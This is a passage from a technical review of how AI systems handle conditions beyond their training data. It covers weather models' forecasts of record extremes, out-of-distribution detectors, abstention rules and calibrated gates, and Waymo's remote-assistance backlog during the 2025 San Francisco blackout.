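HRES does not have this handicap, because it is a single simulation of the weather and not an average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters by comparing HRES with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based runs with slightly different starting conditions. On heat records, HRES forecast higher temperatures than that average more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error. A physics-based average therefore also looks poor on records, which cannot be attributed to a lack of training data.

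Selecting cases by their outcome can distort a comparison, so Zhang and colleagues also compared GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead converted each model's single values into probabilities by the same statistical method. The converted forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than those from HRES in most settings, even at record thresholds. The method fits the conversion to the same data it uses to score the models, so forecasters might not achieve the full gain in practice.

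The objection is weaker against Sun and colleagues. All their versions of FourCastNet were deterministic and trained with the same objective, yet those with strong storms in their training data forecast Category 5 pressures. Averaging may explain why even these forecasts were a little weak, but it does not explain the difference between the versions.

### Judging the probability of a record

A probabilistic model produces many forecasts from one starting point and estimates the probability of a record as the share of those forecasts that exceed the current record. In the example above, a good model would give 16%, even though its average forecast is 2 °C below the record. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not, so lower is better. A forecast of 16% scores 0.71 if the record is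 broken and 0.03 if it is not. Over many such days, the score averages about 0.13, compared with 0.16 for a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also use a score that takes account of how far the weather goes beyond the record r:

score = ∫ from r to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

Here x is the observed temperature, F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, and 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. If the temperature breaks the record, the score penalises a forecast that gave too little probability to temperatures that high. If it doesn't, the score penalises any probability the forecast gave to temperatures above the record.

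They used these scores to compare four probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's ensemble on the weather over land in 2022. Two days ahead, the AI models scored 18–34% better on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. At ten days, these advantages narrowed to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. On wind records two days ahead, three of the models scored 16–19% better, but GenCast-mini, a reduced version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, scored 29% worse. Two of the other three lost their advantage for the most extreme winds at long lead times.

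For heat, the two-day advantage grew to 55–62% at a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record. However, only 28 observations exceeded this threshold, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 observations, WeatherNext 2, a newer Google DeepMind model, had an 18% larger error than the ensemble by a standard score. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can foresee unprecedented heat, so the larger advantage doesn't rule out a cap. The cold results are better evidence, because two standard deviations beyond the record, all four AI models also did better than the ensemble on the events that did occur.

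Wessel and colleagues looked more directly at missed records. Of the heat records over land in 2022, 39–45% were above every run in ECMWF's ensemble, depending on the lead time. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for the operational version of GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all the physics-based runs made 12 and 36 hours earlier, while the AI models gave substantial probability to values near it. A simple statistical correction reduced the ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, which suggests that much of its deficit was a correctable bias. For records three days ahead, the corrected ensemble improved on the original's Brier score by 14%, GenCast by 21% and WeatherNext 2 by 24%.

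### Which data count as the truth

No instrument measures the temperature in every grid cell, so forecasters check their models against a reconstruction, such as ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

The choice can determine which model ranks first. The table gives the two-day forecast errors that Van Velthoven and colleagues reported for 2020, all on the same ERA5 records.

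| Records | GraphCast against ERA5 | HRES against ERA5 | GraphCast against operational analysis | HRES against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 1.42 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.00 | 2.51 | 1.69 | 1.25 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.59 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.16 |

For temperature, whichever model starts its forecasts from the reference data performs best. For wind, HRES performs best against both references, so that part of Zhang and colleagues' finding is more robust. But their temperature result does not depend only on giving each model its own reference, because HRES still performed best when they scored it and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same operational analysis.

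The probabilistic results also depend on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the operational analysis, on which both of their AI models had received additional training. Against ERA5, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The researchers therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, whose readings neither AI model had learned from directly. As with the operational analysis, the AI models did better, by 7–10% at three days. But 50–52% of station records were still higher than every one of their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

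### Cyclones and their winds

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. The models were GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. They scored each path forecast by how much probability it gave to the places where the storm actually went. On the earlier storms, GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble in 68% of the cases they could score, and FourCastNet 3 did so in 58%. On the 2025 storms, FGN beat the ensemble in about 90% of 41 cases, and the operational GenCast did so in 78%.

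In 2025, FGN and GenCast still underestimated cyclones' peak winds at short and medium lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The range of their forecasts also did not match the real uncertainty. The weak winds may come partly from the training data, since ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds and the predicted strengths stayed close to ERA5's even after additional training on operational data. The models did reproduce the link between stronger winds and lower pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the operational analysis.

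These results do not contradict Sun and colleagues' findings, because the training data still included strong cyclones. The results show that probabilistic models can forecast rare storms well when the training data include similar ones. The test used only storms that had occurred, so it could not measure false alarms.

### Generating storms larger than any in training

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a model that continues a storm from its first hours of rain. The researchers trained it on storms from southeast Texas but withheld all 96 storm windows beyond a fixed boundary of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor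 of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity, and this share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

StormGen produced 64 continuations from one hour of Harvey's rain, each lasting between 32 and 96 hours. Their median rainfall over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, compared with a reference figure of 168 mm. StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, and Tsao and colleagues say that its output needs calibration before anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms occur.

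StormGen's task was also easier than FourCastNet's in one important respect, because the researchers told it to generate a storm from an extreme category, which they had defined from the training data. FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme. StormGen shows that a model can combine what it learned from smaller storms into larger ones, but not that it would have predicted Harvey.

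### What the dispute leaves open

Wessel and colleagues say their results "do not rule out" limits on extrapolation and show only that any such limits do not currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. To study these limits separately from forecast performance, they suggest more experiments that remove extremes from the training data. None of the three October studies of global models did this. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have similar difficulties because those models learn from the same historical data. Physics World reports that the group is now testing them.

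The evidence so far does not show that AI models generally fail, or generally succeed, beyond their training data. A model that predicts an average will understate records even if it has learned the weather perfectly, and scoring it only on the records that occurred will make it look as if it cannot predict values above a fixed limit. These two effects could explain much of the reported failure on heat, but not FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones. Its performance on those depended on whether the training data contained storms of similar strength that worked in the same way. Weaker tropical storms were not enough, and neither were equally deep storms with a different mechanism. Moderate heat may be a better guide to extreme heat than weaker storms were to strong cyclones, but nobody has yet tested this by removing the hottest days from training.

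## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and declining to act

In the hurricane experiment, FourCastNet predicted that storms stronger than any in its reduced training data would weaken, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. A system that cannot extrapolate may still be able to recognise that an input is unfamiliar and leave the decision to someone else. An out-of-distribution detector is a program that looks for inputs unlike those the training distribution would produce. Abstention means declining to answer or act because confidence is too low.

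### From a score to an alarm

A detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score falls on the unfamiliar side of a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any answer. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives one photograph a 98% probability of being a cat and another 55%, the second is more likely to trigger an alarm.

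Another kind of score measures distance from the training examples. Before it answers, a network converts an input into a list of numbers z, called features. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input is then

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

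With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average, squared. If that average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an input of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 9.

Engineers can also train several copies of a model and measure how much they disagree. Suppose one copy gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 bit, but each copy's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits measures their disagreement. If both copies had given 50%, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, which would suggest that the picture is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar.

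Engineers usually have no complete collection of unfamiliar inputs, so they often set the threshold using familiar ones. A common choice lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. The miss rate, called FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass at this threshold. Another measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the same measure as the AUC that Guan and Zhou used. Here it is the chance of ranking a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

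When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms are false, as they were for the detector whose precision fell to 15%. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, only 17% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every unfamiliar input.

### Changes visible only across many inputs

A gradual change may leave each input looking ordinary on its own. Sinha and colleagues distinguish sporadic errors, which a robot may be able to tolerate, from the consistent errors of a drone that flies at night with a vision system trained on daytime images. Engineers have to examine many inputs together to detect a lasting change.

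One test for unfamiliar conditions is to count a detector's alarms over many inputs. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, 1,000 familiar inputs should produce about 50 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 80 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though a single alarm is weak evidence.

Another test is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. An engineer takes 1,000 training inputs and 1,000 recent ones, trains the classifier on half of each, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be strong evidence of a shift. Sinha and colleagues cite theoretical results that link the loss of performance under a shift to how well a classifier can tell the two sets apart. But the test also detects harmless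 differences, such as a slight blue tint from a new scanner.

Both calculations assume independent inputs, but a robot's inputs are related to one another. A car's training images come from many trips in mixed weather, but on any one trip it will probably meet only one kind of weather, so eighty alarms might all come from a single shower. Sinha and colleagues consider it a largely open problem to detect harmful shifts during operation with a guarantee that doesn't assume independence.

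### Benchmark results

Researchers test detectors by mixing familiar images with images from other collections. They call a collection "near" if it resembles the familiar images and "far" if it differs greatly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector based on a model that matches images with text. *AOE* (2026) gives results for the plain confidence score. The table combines their figures for ImageNet and for two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). Each text-based result comes from one test collection, while each confidence result is an average over several.

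| Familiar images | Detector | Near: AUROC | Near: miss rate | Far: AUROC | Far: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Text-based | 84.2% | 60.9% | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Text-based | 91.8% | 37.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Text-based | 84.2% | 60.1% | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 88.0% | 48.2% | 90.7% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 80.3% | 54.8% | 77.8% | 58.7% |

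The text-based detector was almost perfect at recognising handwritten digits as foreign to either CIFAR collection, but it missed about 60% of the near images for ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Far images were not always easier to detect; on CIFAR-100, the confidence score did slightly worse on them than on near ones.

The labels are partly a matter of judgement. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as near to ImageNet. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists it as far, which is more common. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that one image labelled far was a re-encoded copy of an image from ImageNet's validation set. The benchmark would have counted an error against any detector that correctly accepted that image.

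Mistakes of this kind make detectors look worse than they are. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), cleaning 11 existing datasets lowered the average miss rate from 22.6% to 12.2%. Easy test images have the opposite effect. The model that did best on other datasets, with an average miss rate of 21.2%, missed 65.0% of the unfamiliar images in the paper's own, harder test.

A buyer also cannot choose a detector by its average result alone. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* compared detectors in 17 domains, and Mahalanobis distance had the best average result but failed badly on ImageNet. *One Model, Many Behaviors* combined 56 versions of one network with 21 detectors and found that results depended on the pairing of version and detector, and that more accurate versions did not reliably detect unfamiliar images better.

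### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better formulas will not solve the problem of recognising unfamiliar inputs. Confidence scores measure how unsure the model is about which known label to choose, and distance scores measure how unusual the input's features are, but neither directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

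A network trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from vehicles, many of which dogs share, and its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

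To estimate how well any distance score could do, Li and colleagues trained an additional classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Ordinary detectors cannot be trained this way because the unfamiliar images are not available in advance. On a difficult near test for ImageNet, the classifier still had an error of more than 5%, even with features from a very large model. They consider this error impossible to remove by changing the score's formula.

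Confidence scores can fail to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Some familiar ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a model is unsure which one to name. The scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Models are also often confident about unfamiliar images. Across 14 models, the average miss rate of confidence-type scores was over 60%.

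Using disagreement among models to detect unfamiliar inputs has a different weakness. With more familiar training data, the uncertainty in the models' parameters falls and their predictions differ less, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that a detector based on this kind of uncertainty performed worse as they added training data.

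Adding an "anything else" class helps only if its examples resemble what the system will meet later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another method trains the model to be unsure about a broad set of unfamiliar images. This improved most detection results but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions.

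Their criticism concerns whether a detector can identify where an input came from, but an operator deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know the risk that it is wrong. A classifier that confidently calls a dog a cat fails by either standard, but in other cases the two standards differ. Judged by the risk of error, an alarm on a photograph with several objects may be useful. An alarm on every image from a new hospital may be a nuisance if the classifier still works there, and Li and colleagues say that many applications need models to cope with such changes rather than flag them. In one of their language tests, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another let through over 95% of examples from a second dataset. But that dataset poses the same kind of question, so the model may have answered many of them correctly.

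### What no detector can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, without assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like, no method for detecting them can be guaranteed to approach the best possible performance as the number of familiar examples grows.

Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, so that the same input could belong to either group. When they do, no detector can avoid both rejecting some familiar inputs and accepting some unfamiliar ones. It can eliminate the first error by accepting everything, or the second by rejecting everything. The best compromise depends on how often unfamiliar inputs will occur, which can't be learned from the training data.

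Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a detector may be unable to learn to separate them. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and half of them, in no particular pattern, are familiar. After 1,000 examples, a detector has seen at most 1,000 of the familiar inputs. It has no basis for distinguishing the remaining familiar inputs, of which there are at least 499,000, from the 500,000 unfamiliar ones. Because the number of possible inputs is finite, enough examples would eventually allow it to do so. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, the absence of overlap is sufficient only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the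 results do not depend on choosing a single threshold.

Detection can still work despite these results, because real inputs usually have patterns. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify several assumptions that make detection learnable. One is that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as its examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

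This helps explain the benchmark results. Handwritten digits are far from photographs, so a suitable gap exists. The network that had learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks had almost no gap between cats and dogs in its features. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm", so developers have to specify which unfamiliar conditions a detector is meant to detect.

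### Chow's rule

Once a system has an estimate of its risk of error, it needs a rule for when to answer. Chow's rule takes its name from Chao Chow, who published an analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost c. If the system's best answer is correct with probability p, answering has an expected cost of

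p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Abstaining costs c whatever the right answer is. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining if 1 − p ≤ c, or

p ≥ 1 − c

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. This rule minimises the expected loss as long as the system's confidence matches its true probability of being right, which may no longer be the case when conditions change.

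The cow and camel classifier shows what can then go wrong, although the rule works well in the training conditions. There, background and shape agree in 860 of every 1,000 photographs, and the classifier is more than 99% confident about those and about 68% confident about the other 140. With c = 0.1, it answers the 860, makes 5 errors and abstains on the rest, for a total loss of 5 + 14 = 19. Without abstention, it would make 50 errors, for a loss of 50.

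After the operator moves the system to the region where the backgrounds are reversed, the features agree on only 140 photographs. The classifier is still more than 99% confident about those, so it answers them all and gets 95 wrong. It abstains on the other 860, which adds 86 to the loss of 95 from errors, for a total of 181. This is much lower than the loss of 950 from the errors it would make without abstention, but higher than the loss of 100 from abstaining every time. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% would not prevent any of the 95 errors, because the classifier's confidence is above 99% on each.

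### A gate under changing traffic

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a more careful version of this procedure works when conditions change. Their "gate" lets a model's answer through only if a score is above a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold using a separate set of labelled examples, called the calibration set, and try to certify that at least 90% of the answers that pass are correct. The gate's precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, and its coverage is the share of all requests for which an answer passes.

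Certifying that a system's error rate is below 10% requires a lot of evidence. If the true rate were 10%, the system would still give n correct answers in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, so engineers need at least 29 answers without an error to bring that probability below 5%. If the true rate is 5%, they need 179 answers to have an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate. To certify 50 groups of requests separately, they need 450 answers per group, or 13,407 per group if the true rate is 9%.

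A higher target also means that the gate lets the model answer fewer requests. Priye and colleagues report that a skin-lesion classifier with 86% accuracy answered 100% of requests at a precision target of 80%, but only 52% at a target of 90%. A content-moderation model with 89% accuracy still answered 97% at the higher target. How many requests a model can still answer depends partly on how well its score separates its correct answers from its errors.

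These guarantees hold only while conditions match those of the calibration set. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using models that sort requests to an automated assistant by what the user wants. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the listed purposes, made up 6.25% of the evaluation data. When they raised that share to 30%, the precision of a gate that kept its old threshold fell to 75.3%.

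The researchers tried to repair the gate by reweighting the calibration set to resemble the new mix of requests. When they used the exact new proportions, precision recovered to 93.5%, but the gate answered only 45.5% of requests. When they estimated the proportions from the data, the gate answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, below the 90% target.

Part of the drawback is that discarding examples leaves less evidence for calibration. Suppose 6.25% of a calibration set is out of scope and an engineer discards in-scope examples until the share is 30%. The engineer can keep all the out-of-scope examples but only about 16% of the others, so roughly a fifth of the set remains. The gate also has to be stricter, because more of the incoming requests have no correct answer on its list.

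Reweighting worked only because the mix of requests had changed. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the inputs the same but changed what counted as the right answer for some of them, a form of concept shift. This turned a fraction of the models' confident, correct answers into errors. The old and new inputs were indistinguishable, so reweighting had nothing to correct, and measuring distance from the training data would not have revealed the change either.

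Only recalibrating with fresh labels helped. When the researchers changed 5% of these answers, it restored precision to 91.3%, at a coverage of 51.7%. When they changed 10%, no version of the gate obtained a certificate, so the gate declined every request. This avoided errors but left all the work to someone else.

Monitoring was often too slow to warn of a smaller change. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that checked 5% of the traffic against the correct answers and compared the results at 40 checkpoints. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change in only 11.3% of cases. Small changes are hard to distinguish from random variation. Among 100 checked answers, an error rate of 5% produces five errors on average and a rate of 7.5% produces seven or eight, which could easily be a chance difference. A monitor that reacted to every such difference would raise many false alarms.

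### Giving up control at a fixed distance

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, propose a simpler safeguard, in which an autonomous system stops or hands control to a human operator when its input is more than a certain distance from its training data.

They tested the idea with networks that steer a simulated car. To create a shift, they changed the brightness of every pixel in recorded images by the same amount, from −120 to +120 on a scale of 0 to 255. At +120 the network clearly no longer steered correctly, and at +80 its performance was borderline. They treated changes of up to 40 in either direction as safe.

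Their preferred measure compares how the brightness levels in two images are distributed. If P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of pixels at level x, calculated over the three colour channels, then

overlap = Σ min(P(x), Q(x))

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no level in common. Sikar and Garcez propose that the system keep control only if the overlap between a camera image and a random training image exceeds 0.40.

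The method is fast and needs no correct answers during operation. In this experiment, large changes in brightness did make the steering worse, and the published overlaps for 20 pairs of images show that the cut-off rejects every change of size 80. But it also rejects 15 of the 40 changes of size 40, although Sikar and Garcez regard changes of that size as safe. In one pair, darkening the second image by 40 gives an overlap of 0.27, while brightening it by 80 gives 0.38, so by this measure the more dangerous change is closer to the training image.

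This happens because images from the same drive already differ in brightness. The two images in that pair had an overlap of 0.61 before any change, and brightening one by 40 raised the overlap to 0.72. Comparing with the whole training set, rather than one random image, might remove some of these anomalies.

Brightness levels also don't show where things are in the picture. A mirror image of a road has the same brightness levels as the original, so the overlap is 1, but a left-hand bend has become a right-hand one and the correct steering is reversed. A measure that detects mirroring could still miss other differences. In Guan and Zhou's pathology experiment, the hospital where the model did well was, by one measure, further from the reference than the hospital where it did badly.

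The ceiling on excess error that Li, Mao and colleagues proved gives some support to a cut-off, since a sufficiently small distance can rule out serious harm. But engineers rarely know how high the ceiling is for a large network, and harm may not begin at any particular distance, so a cautious cut-off may cause many unnecessary handovers. A distance threshold is therefore most useful when engineers have tested how a specific, measurable change, such as brightness, affects the task. Sikar and Garcez did this only with recorded images, where a steering error could not change the next image, so their safe range does not account for errors that accumulate.

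The harm from an error also depends on what the system is doing. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone, which is less likely to crash if it fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away than if it fails to detect a nearby tree. They argue that a monitor should estimate how an error would affect the whole system. They say it can use other sensors or compare a robot's planned grip with one from a conventional method.

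Unlike a classifier, which can return no answer, a robot that declines one action must take another, such as stopping or landing, which has its own risks. In Chow's rule, c, which measures how bad declining is relative to an error, therefore changes with the situation. If stopping a vehicle in an empty car park is a tenth as bad as an error, the vehicle should carry on only when its confidence is at least 90%. If stopping on a motorway is half as bad as an error, the threshold falls to 50%.

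## Falling back and asking for help, with driverless taxis as the case

A driverless taxi that stops driving itself may have passengers inside and traffic behind it, so its designers have to decide what it does instead. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, limits where and when its taxis drive, has them stop if they cannot continue, and employs people to respond remotely to their requests for help. Between December 2025 and November 2026, a power cut, a flooded road and a series of closed freeway lanes exposed different weaknesses in these arrangements.

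### Limits, safe stops and simpler controllers

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which a company or regulator has approved a system. It might include city streets in light rain but exclude freeways and snow. These limits protect people only if the car or its operator detects in time that conditions are about to exceed them. An operator can see a storm in the forecast and send new limits to the whole fleet, but the car itself has to detect an unannounced lane closure.

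If a car cannot or should not finish its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. It usually does this by pulling off to the side of the road. It needs no outside communication to do so, but it needs enough time and somewhere safe to stop. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition of this condition should include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not stop arguably belongs one level lower on the industry's scale of driving automation.

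A third safeguard is to have a simpler controller take over while the system is still moving. Lui Sha described this arrangement, called Simplex, in 2001. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new flight control software and a second controller based on the well-tested control laws of the older 747. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. Engineers verify only the simple controller, proving that it can bring the system to safety from any state in a set S. At every step, a monitor checks whether the complex controller's next action could take the system outside S, and if it could, the simple controller takes over.

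Suppose the simple controller in a car does nothing but brake. It takes over after a delay τ and slows the car at a rate a, so from speed v it needs a distance of

vτ + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 18 metres per second (40 mph), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², needs 9 + 27 = 36 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch before an obstacle is 36 metres away. On an icy road, where the brakes might manage only 2 m/s², the car needs 90 metres, and a monitor that still switches at 36 metres will be too late. Simplex needs no communication, but its guarantee applies only if the engineers' assumptions about the road still hold, the car detects the obstacle, and the state the simple controller aims for, here a standstill, is safe.

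### Remote assistance

Waymo's cars can also send questions to a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these remote agents reply with advice, which the car's software can accept or reject, and that they do not watch the cars continuously or drive them. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that recalls in November covered 4,488 cars. If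 Waymo still had 70 agents on duty by then, each would have had about 64 cars.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often cars ask for help. Waymo and six other developers refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All but Aurora and Tesla gave figures for the delay in their connections. Waymo's typical one-way delay was 150 milliseconds to agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice.

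People usually need far longer than half a second to understand a situation. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how quickly 26 people in a driving simulator took back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and the median was about 6 seconds when the drivers had been reading. At 65 mph, a car travels about 15 metres during a half-second exchange with an agent abroad and about 175 metres in six seconds. The drivers in the study were also already in the car, while a remote agent first has to work out the scene from a video feed. Remote advice is therefore suitable only when the car can safely wait for the answer.

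The remote agent's answer may also be wrong. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, although all seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Several of the companies said their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition if the connection fails and stay there until it returns.

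### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they generally recognised the situation and had a workable rule for it.

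Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The blackout caused a surge in these requests that created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes social media videos of taxis stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Smith noticed that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so an agent might have had to free one before another could move.

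Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith suggested that the power cut might have disabled the wireless network, that the cars might have rejected all the agents' advice, or that Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests poorly once there were too many. Judging by Waymo's account, it lacked the capacity to answer all the requests. Poor sorting could also have made delays grow faster than that shortage alone would explain.

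### Why the whole fleet asks at once

One agent for every 43 cars is enough if the cars need help at different times. On an ordinary day they mostly do, because one car meets a badly parked lorry while another meets a fallen branch. In a blackout, the cars meet the same problem at the same time. They also run the same software, so if one car needs help at a dark traffic signal, the others probably will too.

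Suppose that 600 driverless taxis are in the affected area, 20 agents are available to help them, and each request takes one minute to answer. The agents can then answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once an hour, or about 10 requests a minute in total. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in the same minute only about once every 600 minutes, and the agents soon catch up.

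Now suppose that in a blackout each car needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. Without any waiting, the cars would make about 55 requests a minute, but the agents can still answer only 20. Each of the 600 cars therefore gets an answer once every 30 minutes on average. It spends 10 of those minutes driving, one being helped and the remaining 19 waiting. At any moment, 600 × 19/30 = 380 cars are standing still in a queue. In general, when N cars overload n agents, each answer takes s minutes and each car drives for T minutes between requests, the average wait is

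W = Ns/n − T − s

| Assumed situation | Driving time between requests | Agents | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 60 minutes | 20 | almost none | almost none |
| Blackout | 10 minutes | 20 | 19 minutes | 380 |
| Blackout, twice as many agents | 10 minutes | 40 | 4 minutes | 160 |
| Blackout, cars ask half as often | 20 minutes | 20 | 9 minutes | 180 |

The calculation ignores the jams that waiting cars cause. These would slow the other cars and might lead to more requests for help. Even without these effects, doubling the staff would leave 160 cars stationary. The company would need about 55 agents to keep up, and on an ordinary day most of them would have nothing to do.

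The queue also changes what a car should do when it is unsure, because a longer wait raises the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule. Asking does little harm if the reply comes in seconds, but much more if the car will block a junction for 19 minutes. A car that doesn't account for the queue will ask too often when the wait is long.

Waymo decided to reduce the number of confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale. After the blackout, it began an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". During the blackout itself, people at Waymo made the decisions for the whole fleet. They paused the service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

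### A car that detected the flood

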